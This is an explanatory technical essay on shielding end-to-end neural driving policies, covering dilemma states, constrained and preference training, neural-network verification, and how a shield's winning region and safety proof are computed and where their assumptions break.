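# Shielding an end-to-end driving policy in dilemma states: what is enforced, what is explained and what is only tested

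## The end-to-end policy, the shield and the dilemma state

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that takes in a car's sensor data and outputs a planned path or a driving command. Engineers train the whole network on recorded or simulated driving instead of writing its rules by hand. Its decisions are hard to interpret because they depend on a very large number of trained weights, and no single weight represents a rule such as "give way". Some manufacturers therefore run a separate program, which computer scientists call a shield, that checks each output against a stated rule and replaces any output that breaks it. The shield can usually substitute a harmless action, such as slowing down. In a dilemma state, every action open to the car leads to harm, so a rule can only rank the actions.

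### One car on one street

A car is doing 50 km/h on a two-way city street, with oncoming traffic on its left, a cyclist on its right and a row of parked vans beyond the cyclist. The state is everything at that moment that affects what can happen next, including the positions and speeds of the car, the cyclist and the oncoming vehicles, how slippery the road is, and a pedestrian standing behind one of the vans. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the sensors, as camera images and perhaps radar and lidar (laser ranging) returns. While the van hides the pedestrian, she is part of the state but not the observation. An action is either a direct command for specific amounts of braking and steering, or a trajectory, which is a path with speeds for the next few seconds. The policy is the mapping from observations to actions, and the car's computer applies it many times a second.

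Engineers have traditionally built this mapping in stages. A perception module turns the images into a list of objects (a cyclist, one and a half metres to the right), a prediction module estimates how each object will move, and a planning module picks a path. People can test each stage alone and read what passes between them. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two drawbacks. Engineers may tune perception for detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning, and the object list leaves out information that was in the sensor data. For example, the planner can't take account of a cyclist glancing over her shoulder if the list has no field for it.

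End-to-end training removes those hand-made interfaces. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, wrote, "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs", in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. A gradient measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error in the final output, so an error in the steering can be used to correct even the earliest layers that process the image. A network called ALVINN mapped road images to steering commands before modern deep learning, and PilotNet, trained on human driving, later did the same on real roads.

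Two points in the survey by Guan and colleagues matter when adding a check to such a network. First, "end-to-end" once meant a network that turned camera images directly into steering commands, but many current systems keep object lists, maps or occupancy grids inside the network, and some keep safety filters. They still count as end-to-end because training ties all these parts to the final driving task. Second, a policy that learns by copying drivers can stray from what the drivers did, reach situations that are rare in its training data, and make further errors there. Dilemma states are among the rarest situations in driving data, so the policy's output is likely to have the least training data to support it when the stakes are highest.

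### The shield

A shield sits between the policy and the car's brakes and steering. At every step it receives the policy's proposed action and an estimate of the state, and it checks the action against the rule. If the action passes, the car executes it unchanged. If it fails, the shield checks any other actions the policy has proposed. If none passes, the shield executes a fallback that the designers fixed in advance, typically hard braking in lane. An intervention occurs whenever the shield replaces the policy's output. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) call this arrangement post-shielding. In the variant they call pre-shielding, the shield first gives the policy a list of safe actions, and the policy picks from it.

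An action is safe if, under the shield's model of the road, the car can still keep the rule afterwards. Steering into an empty lane that ends at a wall breaks no rule immediately, but it is unsafe if the car can no longer stop before the wall. The modelled states with at least one safe action form the winning region, a term from game theory, and the shield is meant to keep the car inside it. Designers compute the shield from a written specification of forbidden behaviour and an abstract model of the surroundings. Neither refers to the network, so the resulting proof applies however well or badly the policy is trained.

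The arrangement is older than learned driving. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which ran a complex, high-performance controller alongside a simple, verified one and switched to the simple one before the system left the region from which it could recover. In 2015 Bloem and colleagues showed how an algorithm could generate the checker from a logical specification for reactive systems, which are programs that respond to inputs indefinitely, such as traffic-light controllers. In 2018 Alshiekh and colleagues extended the method to reinforcement learning, so that software could obey a rule even while learning by trial and error. The basic idea has changed less than the controllers it is applied to, since Simplex guarded against mistakes in a controller that people had written and could reread, whereas an end-to-end policy is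 learned from data.

### What the companies describe

Nearly all the public detail about such checks in production cars comes from the companies that build them, in posts meant for customers and regulators, so it should be given the weight of a company's description of its own product.

The plainest case is NVIDIA's software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, describes as a "dual-stack architecture" that pairs an end-to-end driving system with a parallel classical safety stack. "Classical" here means conventional software rather than one large learned model. In another post, NVIDIA adds that the learned stack does the core driving while the classical one supplies redundancy and "safety guardrails". The system is sold as driver assistance, at a level NVIDIA's *Mercedes Benz* page calls "Level 2++", so a human still supervises. Kani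 also reports that the CLA got the highest overall score of 2025 from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test body. That score covers the whole vehicle, including its crash structure, and doesn't show how often the classical stack overrules the network or by what rule.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer in its driverless taxis that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and acts as "a hard backstop". In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, said the reason for the layer is that even the best models "still hallucinate". The layer resembles a textbook shield, except that Waymo calls it "AI-based" and lists reinforcement learning among its techniques. A proof about a shield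 needs a checker whose behaviour follows from a specification. If part of the checker is learned, somebody has to establish that this part is right, which is the problem the checker was meant to avoid.

The onboard layer may also not be fully independent of the policy it checks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that one component of the company's foundation model generates both the vehicle's trajectories and the "signals for trajectory validation". If the onboard layer relies on those signals, one error in the shared model can make both the trajectory and its check wrong. Waymo does not say how much the layer depends on them. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, interpreted the post as an effort to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets, which may explain why it gives little detail of this kind.

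Mobileye and General Motors both use the phrase "compound AI" for designs that mix learned and hand-built parts. In Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025), the hand-built part includes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for things like safe following distance. Mobileye presents these as principles that a network need not learn, but does not claim in the post that RSS overrides a learned planner. Agarwal's *Compound AI* (2026), written for General Motors, describes guardrails that act directly on trajectories and cover physics, drivable space and safety margins.

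Wayve is a British company that sells a learned driving system to carmakers. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that hybrids of a rules-based stack and a learned one often "get the worst of both worlds". He also does not think more data will fix the network's errors. He wants an architecture that is learned throughout and still "safe by design", but he does not specify what in the design would make it safe. When Uber began offering rides in Wayve-driven cars in London in 2026, a licensed operator sat on board, according to The Citizen's *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis*.

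*Article 39*, Tesla's case for European approval of its supervised driving system FSD, calls the learned trajectory "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" and relies instead on measured collision rates and an attentive human driver. Of the safety features Tesla lists, automatic emergency braking is the most similar to a shield, but it follows a narrow rule, which is to brake when the car may hit something. Tesla reports 74 to 84 per cent fewer activations with FSD engaged than in manual driving in North America, so the braking function evidently stays on while the network drives.

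Kani, Agarwal, Waymo and Mobileye all leave one thing out of these posts: what the check does when every available path breaks a limit.

### The dilemma state

The pedestrian steps out from behind the van 10 m ahead of the car, too close for the car to stop. Swerving left would take it into oncoming traffic, swerving right would hit the cyclist, and braking in lane would still hit the pedestrian, but at a lower speed.

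In a dilemma state, a shield whose rule is "hit nobody" has no action it can allow. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that it is formally impossible to compute a shield where no safe action exists, and that the practical answer is to lower the safety requirement if one can. On the street, a lower requirement might be to brake as hard as possible and not steer towards anyone, which the car can do. A rule like this, which prescribes or excludes actions in a dilemma state, is a dilemma rule. No algorithm derives it from "hit nobody", so a person has to choose it and, in doing so, take a position on whom the car may endanger for whose sake.

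Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports a Stanford researcher's view that the social contract drivers already live under resolves the "trolley problem", the philosophical puzzle of whether to divert a runaway tram from several people towards one. Elluswamy would leave the choice to training. He writes that self-driving cars "are constantly subject to mini-trolley problems" and that networks trained on human data pick up human values. But in both of his examples, driving round a puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane, some action harms nobody. The examples show that a network can learn trade-offs from ordinary driving, but they don't show what it has learned about cyclists and pedestrians from situations that are rare in its training data.

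A dilemma state also differs from a state that is merely outside the winning region, because in a dilemma state harm is already unavoidable. Half a second earlier, the pedestrian was still behind the van. A shield with a worst-case model, in which she might step out at any moment, would already have classed the car as outside the winning region, because some behaviour of hers could make harm unavoidable. In such states the pedestrian nearly always stays on the kerb and no one is harmed.

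### Bounded, understood, obeyed

On the road, a car with a shield can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others: its output is bounded, its network is understood, and it obeys the rule. People who hear that a car has a shield tend to assume all three.

Suppose the shield enforces the dilemma rule above and the network proposes a swerve to the right. The shield rejects the swerve and applies the brakes. It would do this for any network, provided that it perceives the street correctly and the brakes perform as modelled. This is a structural guarantee, which follows from how the system is built, so testing the network adds no evidence for it. The evidence consists of the written rule, a proof that the shield passes only what the rule allows, an inspection confirming that no command reaches the wheels without passing through the shield, and the list of assumptions.

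The network may have proposed the swerve because its layers carried no trace of the cyclist, or because training left it with a general tendency to steer away from the nearest obstacle. The shield brakes in either case. Telling the two apart requires an interpretation, an account of what in the network produces its outputs, which can be tested by whether it predicts the outputs in untried situations. Agarwal concedes that end-to-end systems with guardrails are safer than the bare network but remain difficult to introspect and validate. He is arguing for his own company's design, but his reasoning does not depend on that. Kendall is more hopeful about the tools for understanding networks, though he calls it naive to expect a single line of code or a single cause behind each outcome. Whichever of them is right about the tools, the understanding would have to come from studying the network.

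Suppose instead that it is raining at dusk and the perception system misses the cyclist. The network proposes the same swerve, and the shield allows it because its model of the street contains no cyclist. The proof is still valid, but the car has broken the rule. How often this happens depends on sensors, weather and streets, and people can learn it only by testing. The result is a statistical claim that holds for the kind of driving sampled.

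The largest public example comes from Tesla. Over nearly two billion miles in 2025, the company reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. Tesla adds that it could not control for traffic density, weather or time of day, and that the figures are associations, not causal estimates. The figures also describe a network with a human supervisor. They are of limited use for assessing a dilemma rule, because a collision rate does not separate crashes in which the car had a way out from those in which it had none, or record which harm the car's action caused. Tesla's 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities do not supply this information either, since each is an encounter with something like a traffic light, a roundabout or a crosswalk. Evidence about the dilemma rule has to come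 from deliberately putting the system into the dilemma, for instance in a counterfactual test that runs it twice on the same street, once with the cyclist and once without.

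## Choosing between training the rule in and checking the output

A builder who wants the car on the two-way street to brake without steering towards anyone can train the network to do so, or leave it unchanged and check the actions it proposes. Koenighofer and colleagues sort the methods of safe reinforcement learning into shaping the reward, adding a separate cost with a limit on it, and blocking unsafe actions at runtime. The first two train the rule in, as does fine-tuning on preferences, which came to driving from language models. Training changes how likely the network is to propose each action, but only the runtime check determines which actions the car may execute.

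### Penalties, limits and preferences

In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for the results. Training adjusts its weights to favour the actions that earned more reward. The simplest way to add a rule is to subtract a penalty whenever the car breaks it, but training weighs that penalty against everything else in the reward. Suppose a collision loses 1,000 points and each second of delay loses one. Pulling into a gap that saves a second, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a collision, loses 0.1 points on average and gains one, so the highest-scoring policy takes the gap. A larger penalty lowers the collision risk the policy will accept, but a very large one can teach the car to stand still. Koenighofer and colleagues add that even a fully trained agent, choosing the actions it rates best, may choose an unsafe one.

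Constrained training sets a limit instead of a price. Let J_r(π) be the total reward expected over a trip under policy π, and J_c(π) the total cost expected, where each violation of the rule costs one. The training problem is then:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here d is a budget that the designer chooses. The most common algorithms turn the limit back into a penalty of adjustable size, written λ. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on motion planning for cars, the objective takes this form:

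minimise over π, and maximise over λ ≥ 0, the quantity −J_r(π) + λ(J_c(π) − d)

λ rises while the policy exceeds its budget, which penalizes violations more heavily, and falls while the policy stays under budget. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the policy may break the constraint while λ is still adjusting, and that an expected-cost constraint is not a hard safety filter. It also describes Constrained Policy Optimization, which keeps each update small and checks a local estimate of the expected cost before accepting it, though the constraint still applies to an average.

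Dilemma states are so rare that they barely affect that average. Suppose d allows one violation in 10,000 trips and the car meets a dilemma once in a million trips. A network that breaks the dilemma rule every time then reaches only a hundredth of that limit. In principle, setting d to zero would rule out every violation with a nonzero probability. But training estimates J_c from a sample of trips, and if that sample contains no dilemma, the estimate is the same whatever the network would do in one. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) therefore goes too far when it says that an overtaking policy trained with such a multiplier "strictly adheres" to its safety constraints. The paper constrains an expected total, which a second network estimates, and limiting that total does not determine what happens in any one overtaking manoeuvre.

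Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of trajectories and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. In *DriveDPO* (2025), the preferred trajectory is both human-like and safe, while the rejected one is close to the human driver's path but scores badly on safety. This corrects a weakness of imitation, because a distance-based error measure gives nearly the same score to two paths half a metre apart, even if one of them hits a cyclist. In a dilemma state there is no safe trajectory to prefer, so developers must choose a dilemma rule before they can build a pair.

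Simulated dilemmas are easy to produce, so a builder could fill the training set with them. That would probably help in scenes that resemble the simulated ones, but we would have to test how well it carries over to real scenes, such as a van in the rain. Retraining can also change how the policy handles ordinary driving.

### Two driving studies

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) trained a network that takes a camera image and a text description of the car's speed and route, and produces throttle, steering and a written explanation. They first trained it to imitate an automated driver, using about 20,000 images from the CARLA simulator, and then fine-tuned it on three checks drawn from the UK Highway Code. The checks are whether the car suits its speed to conditions, keeps a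 safe following distance, and slows for people who have priority at crossings and junctions.

For each image, they sampled four candidate actions and used a simple model of vehicle motion to project each one a short way ahead. A logic program then gave the action +1 for each applicable rule it satisfied and −1 for each it broke. The reward was essentially the average of these scores, minus a penalty for departing from what the automated driver had done. The results below compare the best of three training variants with imitation alone on about 3,600 images kept out of training. Scores for single rules run from −1 (always broken) to +1 (always kept) and count only images where the rule applies.

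| | Imitation only | After rule training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Yielding | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Speed | +0.92 | +1.00 |
| Following distance | +0.75 | +0.80 |

The imitating network never slowed when it had to yield, but after retraining with a reward it always did. Its compliance with the speed rule on icy roads rose from 43.6 to 100 per cent. Dagda and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to the demonstrations, which did not always follow the rule. A reward can therefore teach a rule that imitation missed, provided the rule applies often in the training scenes.

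Following distance improved much less. The reported violation rate after training is 5.9 per cent, but a score of 0.80 corresponds to about one violation in ten applicable images, so the 5.9 per cent figure probably includes images where the rule did not apply. The researchers suggest that following distance depends too much on what other vehicles do for a policy to master it through this kind of training.

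They also retrained the network with one rule at a time left out of the reward. When they removed the speed rule and kept the yielding rule, yielding violations rose from 0.0 to 5.4 per cent, nearly as high as the 6.1 per cent after removing the yielding rule itself. These figures fit poorly with their conclusion that each rule mainly teaches its own behaviour. Anyone who changes one trained-in rule therefore needs to test the others again.

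The best variant also braked more in straight driving, where braking made up 38.7 per cent of its actions, against about 30 per cent for the other two variants. The yielding check tests only whether the car starts to slow, so a variant that brakes often would pass some of the time even without detecting the pedestrian. The pass rates are also limited evidence of how the network would perform on a road, because it was tested on recorded images and its actions did not change what it saw next. In addition, the same vision-language model supplied the scene facts for both the reward and the test, so a pedestrian it missed would be absent from both. None of the three rules covers a dilemma state.

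Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, tested a learned policy in closed-loop simulation, where each action affects what the car faces next. They used 1,708 urban scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving. The original policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 scenarios and stayed safe in the other 1,464. As a baseline for their own method, they retrained all the policy's weights by conventional reinforcement learning on scenarios where it had driven unsafely. The retrained policy handled 45.5 per cent of the 244 safely, but stayed safe in only 871 of the 1,464. Unsafe scenarios therefore roughly tripled, from 244 to about 726. Training on failures alone makes this kind of forgetting more likely, and mixing in ordinary driving would probably reduce it. But the same weights produce the car's behaviour in every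 scene, so an update meant for one kind of scene can still make the driving worse in another.

Guan and Li's own method leaves the original network unchanged and adds a smaller trained part that corrects its trajectories. A gate switches the correction on when separate estimates indicate that the original policy is heading into danger and that the car can still get back to a state the policy can handle. The method made 117 of the 244 unsafe scenarios safe, but 13 of the 1,464 safe scenarios became unsafe. The total number of unsafe scenarios therefore fell from 244 to 140, or by 43 per cent, whereas the abstract reports a 48 per cent reduction in safety incidents.

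They also prove that the car avoids collisions as long as every disturbance leaves it in a recoverable state. The proof assumes exact knowledge of which states are recoverable, but the software they tested estimates this with neural networks. The method also does not help in a dilemma state. If the car enters one with the gate closed, and the estimates are right, the gate stays closed and the original network keeps driving.

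### Proving the rule about the network

A trained-in rule could still come with a guarantee if someone proved that the finished network obeys it, which is what neural-network verification attempts. Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, a verifier tries to prove that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X, including inputs that nobody would think to test. The leading tools bound each layer's outputs using the bounds on the layer before it. If the final bounds fall inside Y, the proof is complete. If they are too loose, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, until it finds a proof or a counterexample or runs out of time.

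Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far this had come by July 2026. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The networks were mostly far smaller than a modern driving policy, or the question about them was narrow:

- The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, have about 13,000 weights and five inputs.
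- The vision transformers in the benchmark for that architecture have 68,000 to 76,000 weights and two or three layers. Their designers shrank them to make verification feasible, and they classify about 60 per cent of small test pictures correctly.
- VGG16, an image classifier, has 138 million weights, but its 18 problems concern small pixel changes to given photographs.

The model that Dagda and colleagues fine-tuned has about two billion weights, over 25,000 times as many as those small transformers. Kaulen also contributed a test on image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. Even with 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems (about 5 per cent), and on 14 per cent of the problems for one network. The verifiers need checking too, since eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

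Size may not remain the main obstacle. A two-person team built Vibecheck, the tool that came second, in two months, largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Someone would still have to define X for a faster verifier.

For ACAS Xu, it is easy to specify the inputs a rule covers, because the five inputs are numbers describing the aircraft's situation and the rule can give a range for each. For a camera-based policy, "if a pedestrian is ahead, brake" requires the set of all images in which a pedestrian is ahead, and there is no agreed definition of that set in terms of pixel values. The pedestrian may be wearing a raincoat, or show only a shoulder past the van, and a poster of a person on the van's side should not count. A pedestrian detector could define the set, but the detector is itself a network, and the proof would then rely on a set that includes the detector's mistakes.

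Researchers use substitutes, and many proofs cover all images within a tiny distance of one labelled photograph, for instance those with no colour value changed by more than 1/255 of its range. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, object that such pixel-by-pixel bounds miss many real-world effects, and they model geometric changes to the image instead. One competition benchmark similarly uses camera shifts of around a hundredth of a millimetre.

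Other researchers put an image-generating network in front of the controller and verify the two as one. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a controller that "always predicts a RIGHT turn if the input image indicates a RIGHT turn". The formal version sets bounds on the combined network's inputs and does not define a right turn in pixels. A competition benchmark similarly describes a scene with a vehicle ahead using one number for the vehicle's distance and four for the surroundings. Such a proof covers the images the generator can produce, but only data can show how well these match a real street. The guarantee in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) is partly probabilistic, as the title indicates.

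A runtime shield's proof avoids this problem because the shield's rule refers to modelled positions and speeds, but the sensors still have to supply those values.

### The case for training the rule in

Training can produce earlier and gentler reactions than a check. On the street with the parked vans, a network trained to slow where pedestrians may appear can do so gently before the car reaches the first van. A shield that reacts only to detected people would allow 50 km/h until someone appeared, then brake hard. A shield with a worst-case model would slow the car earlier, but it would do so for every van. Training does not guarantee a smooth ride, though. Guan and Li's retrained policy made better progress than the original but scored substantially worse on comfort, and Dagda and colleagues left comfort out of their reward.

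A trained-in rule also avoids a conflict between two controllers. After a shield brakes, the car is in a state the network did not plan for and may rarely have seen in training. The network may propose the same swerve a fraction of a second later, and the shield must override it again. Guan and Li criticise runtime checks for blocking the immediate hazard without considering whether the original policy can drive on safely after the intervention. Their design still switches between two sources of control. To reduce false switching, it turns the correction on when the safety estimate drops below 0.3 and off only when the estimate rises above 0.9.

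The best argument for training is that it can produce manoeuvres that a simple check never would. In one of Guan and Li's scenarios, the car approaches a red light while another vehicle moves in from the side. The original policy slows the car, then brakes harder, and the two vehicles collide. The trained correction intervenes three times, for less than a second each, speeding the car up from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s and moving it slightly left. The car gets past with about half a metre to spare. Removing either of the first two corrections led to a crash. A shield whose only fallback is hard braking could not have done this. But the method counts only collisions and leaving the drivable area as unsafe, so making the car obey the red light requires another rule.

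### When to do both

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises that physical systems often need safeguards in both training and deployment. Using both is the sensible default for a driving policy when the builder can retrain the network and state the rule in a form that a runtime check can evaluate. Training suits behaviour that depends on anticipation, such as slowing beside parked vans or leaving a cyclist more room, and it should reduce how often the shield acts. The dilemma rule belongs in the runtime check because training offers the least assurance in states that the network has hardly ever encountered.

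A builder who buys a network and cannot retrain it can only check its output. Training alone is reasonable for preferences that nobody can write as a test on a trajectory, such as courtesy when merging, provided lapses do little harm.

The shield can also run during training, but the reward has to be assigned carefully. If the network proposes a swerve but the shield brakes instead, and the drive ends well, a careless set-up credits the good result to the swerve. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the action the shield chose. They also warn that constant overriding can slow learning by limiting what the network tries. To counter this, they suggest that the shield pick a safe action close to the one proposed, or the next safe one on the network's own ranked list.

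The builder has to retest ordinary driving after every round of retraining, because Guan and Li's retrained policy failed in 593 scenarios that the original had handled safely.

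## Building a shield where a safe action exists

Before a shield can pass or reject an action, its designer must work out which actions leave the car able to keep the rule. The designer usually starts from collisions and works backwards to the states where a collision is unavoidable.

### From a rule to a winning region

The designer first writes the rule as a set of unsafe states, U. For "hit nobody", U contains every modelled state in which the car overlaps a person or another vehicle. A timing rule also fits if the state includes a clock. For "never stand on a level crossing for more than five seconds", U contains the states in which the clock has passed five seconds. A rule such as "reach the destination eventually" does not fit, because no finite stretch of driving can break it.

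The shield enforces only what U expresses. If U covers only collisions, the shield allows a car to stay parked forever. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty route commands, such as one that skipped a required checkpoint, in 108 runs per method. Three monitors that checked only driving safety detected none of the faults. A monitor that also checked the route raised the share of completed missions from about 44 per cent with no monitor to 73 per cent.

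The designer then models the road as a two-player game. The car picks an action, and the other road users, treated as a single opponent, respond with any move the model allows. Few drivers or pedestrians want a crash, but treating them as an opponent means the designer only has to decide which responses are possible, not how likely each one is.

Koenighofer and colleagues describe the algorithm, which builds up a set D of dangerous states:

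1. Put every unsafe state into D.
2. Add every state in which, whatever the car does, the other road users have a response that leads into D.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

The process must stop because the model has finitely many states, and the computing time grows in proportion to the size of the model. The states left outside D form the winning region, W. In each state in W, the car has at least one safe action, meaning one that keeps it in W whatever the others do, since otherwise step 2 would have added the state to D.

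The model can have an enormous number of states. Suppose it describes a car, a cyclist and a pedestrian by two position coordinates and two speed coordinates each, with 20 possible values per coordinate. That makes 20¹² states, or about four million billion. Koenighofer and colleagues report shields for models with billions of states, and they recommend leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the destination. For real streets, engineers mostly use formulas or calculations made during the drive, but a small example shows the logic that all these methods share.

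### A car and an obstacle

A car approaches a stationary obstacle in a lane divided into cells. Let d be the number of free cells between the car and the obstacle, and v the car's speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step the car changes v by at most 1 and then moves v cells. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) uses a car model that also updates speed before position. A state is unsafe if d is below zero.

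The first pass adds three states to D, which are d = 0 at speed 2 and d = 0 or 1 at speed 3. At d = 1 and speed 3, for instance, the car can slow only to speed 2, so it moves two cells into a gap of one. The second pass adds d = 2 at speed 3, because braking leads to d = 0 at speed 2, which is already in D, and holding speed hits the obstacle at once. The third pass adds nothing, so the algorithm stops.

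A formula gives the same result. If the car brakes as hard as it can from speed v, it covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 0 cells before it stops, which is v(v − 1)/2. A state is therefore in W exactly when

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2

If d is smaller, even the hardest braking ends in a collision, and any gentler choice moves the car further and leaves it going faster. To check an action, the shield applies the formula to the resulting state. A new speed u is safe if d − u ≥ u(u − 1)/2, which simplifies to d ≥ u(u + 1)/2.

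| New speed | Free cells needed before the step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 |

At d = 5 and speed 3, the shield allows only braking, because holding speed needs six free cells. At d = 6, it also allows holding speed. At d = 2 and speed 3, the car can no longer avoid a collision, because braking to 2 uses up both free cells and the car hits the obstacle at speed 1 in the next step. A one-step check would let the car hold speed at d = 5 and reach this state, because two free cells remain after the move.

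The obstacle in this example never moves, so the opponent has no moves to choose from. Suppose the obstacle is instead a van that can roll back one cell in any step. The car cannot reverse, so a van that keeps rolling eventually hits it, even if the car has stopped. The algorithm then puts every state into D, and the winning region is empty. The designer has to restrict the van's moves or change the rule, for instance by counting contact as unsafe only while the car is moving. Under that rule, a car at speed 3 needs five free cells, compared with three when the obstacle is stationary. Either change requires a judgement about what the car is responsible for.

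### Before or after the policy chooses

Pre-shielding and post-shielding can use the same winning region. At d = 3 and speed 2, the safe new speeds are 1 and 2, and a pre-shield restricts the policy to those. If the policy proposes accelerating to 3, a post-shield substitutes 1 or 2, depending on the preference the designer built in.

Pre-shielding needs a policy that accepts a list of permitted actions. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms have versions that do, but a trained driving network that outputs a trajectory usually has no such input, and the safe trajectories would be too many to list. Post-shielding is therefore normally the practical choice for an end-to-end policy. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a runtime system for end-to-end driving, uses a verifier to check the network's proposals. If the verifier rejects them all, a separate recovery policy plans the trajectory. A proof about such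 a system has to cover the recovery policy too, because its output also controls the car.

A shield could keep the rule by ignoring the policy and braking at every step. The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) therefore also compares shields by the situations in which they override a given policy. For games like the one above, it proves that a shield allowing every action that stays in W overrides a policy only where every other correct shield would too. The proof shows that a shield allowing an action that leaves W cannot be correct, because some policy would choose that action and the other road users could then force a collision.

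A shield that overrides the policy less often can also intervene later. Suppose the car starts nine cells from the obstacle and the policy always proposes speed 3. The shield lets the car cover six cells at full speed, then brakes as hard as possible for three steps, stopping it with no free cell before the obstacle. Guan and Li object that checks of this general kind may miss the best time to intervene. A designer can make the shield brake earlier by enlarging U, for example by requiring two free cells at all times, but the shield will then override the policy more often.

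Cano Córdoba's comparison also treats every override equally, so a slight correction counts as much as full braking. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis and Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by replacing an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Even so, a shield can determine much of what a vehicle does. In one of the paper's tests, a learned policy flew a simulated drone through tunnels full of boxes, and the shield changed its commands in 5,078 of 5,760 steps. The average change was 1.13 m/s, and the drone's top speed was 5 m/s.

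### The proof and its assumptions

If the car starts in W and the shield lets it execute only safe actions, the car never enters an unsafe state. This follows by induction on the number of steps.

The car is in W at step 0 by assumption. If it is in W at step t, at least one safe action is available, so the shield can execute either the policy's proposal, if that is safe, or a safe replacement. By definition, a safe action keeps the car in W at step t + 1 however the other road users respond. The car is therefore in W at every step. The algorithm began by putting all unsafe states into D, so W contains none of them and the car never reaches one.

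This argument assumes only that the policy proposes actions, so the result holds for every policy. Under Cano Córdoba's definition, a shield is correct only if every policy it shields follows the rule.

The replacement must also be a safe action. In the example, braking is safe everywhere in W. With a lorry close behind, hard braking may be unsafe, and the induction would then fail for a shield that always used it as the replacement.

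The proof also assumes that the model is correct, which it is not in the small example. Let one cell be 5 m and one step be one second. Speed 3 is then 54 km/h, and slowing by 1 per step means braking at 5 m/s². According to the formula, a car at that speed is safe with 15 m of free road. But the modelled car drops to its new speed at once, whereas a real car slows gradually over each second. The real car therefore needs 22.5 m to stop, and would hit an obstacle 15 m away at about 31 km/h. The error is in the model, not the induction. A cautious designer would have the modelled car move at its old speed before it slows, which raises the required distance to 30 m.

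Engineers can check a model of a vehicle against the vehicle itself. Kochdumper and colleagues recorded how a 51 cm model car responded to commands, and chose error bounds wide enough to cover everything in the recordings. The trained policy drove this car into an obstacle without the shield, but with it the car went round the obstacle and reached its goal. The bounds cover only what was recorded, so a wet floor would require new recordings.

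The shield also needs the true state as input, and perception errors are a large subject of their own. Even an accurate measurement is slightly out of date by the time the brakes act. Cano Córdoba therefore builds a maximum delay into the game, so that an action counts as safe only if it is safe in every state the road could reach within that delay. Kochdumper and colleagues reserve a fixed time for the shield's computation, predict every state the car could be in at the end of it, and check safety from those states. If the computation overruns, the car keeps to its last safe plan or carries out an emergency manoeuvre.

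Finally, the car has to start inside W. The theorem gives no guarantee for a car at d = 2 and speed 3, so the designer needs a separate rule for what the shield should do in that state.

### When some risk has to be allowed

A worst-case model can rule out driving altogether. If any oncoming car might swerve across the centre line at any moment, no speed on a two-way street is safe. Koenighofer and colleagues similarly note that assuming sensors never fail is too optimistic, while assuming they always fail leaves no usable sensor data to compute with. The alternative is to give each outcome a probability and set a limit on risk.

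Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Let p_h(s) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from s, if the car acts as cautiously as possible throughout. For an unsafe state, p_h(s) is 1. For any other state, p_0(s) is 0 and

p_h(s) = minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p_{h−1}(s′)

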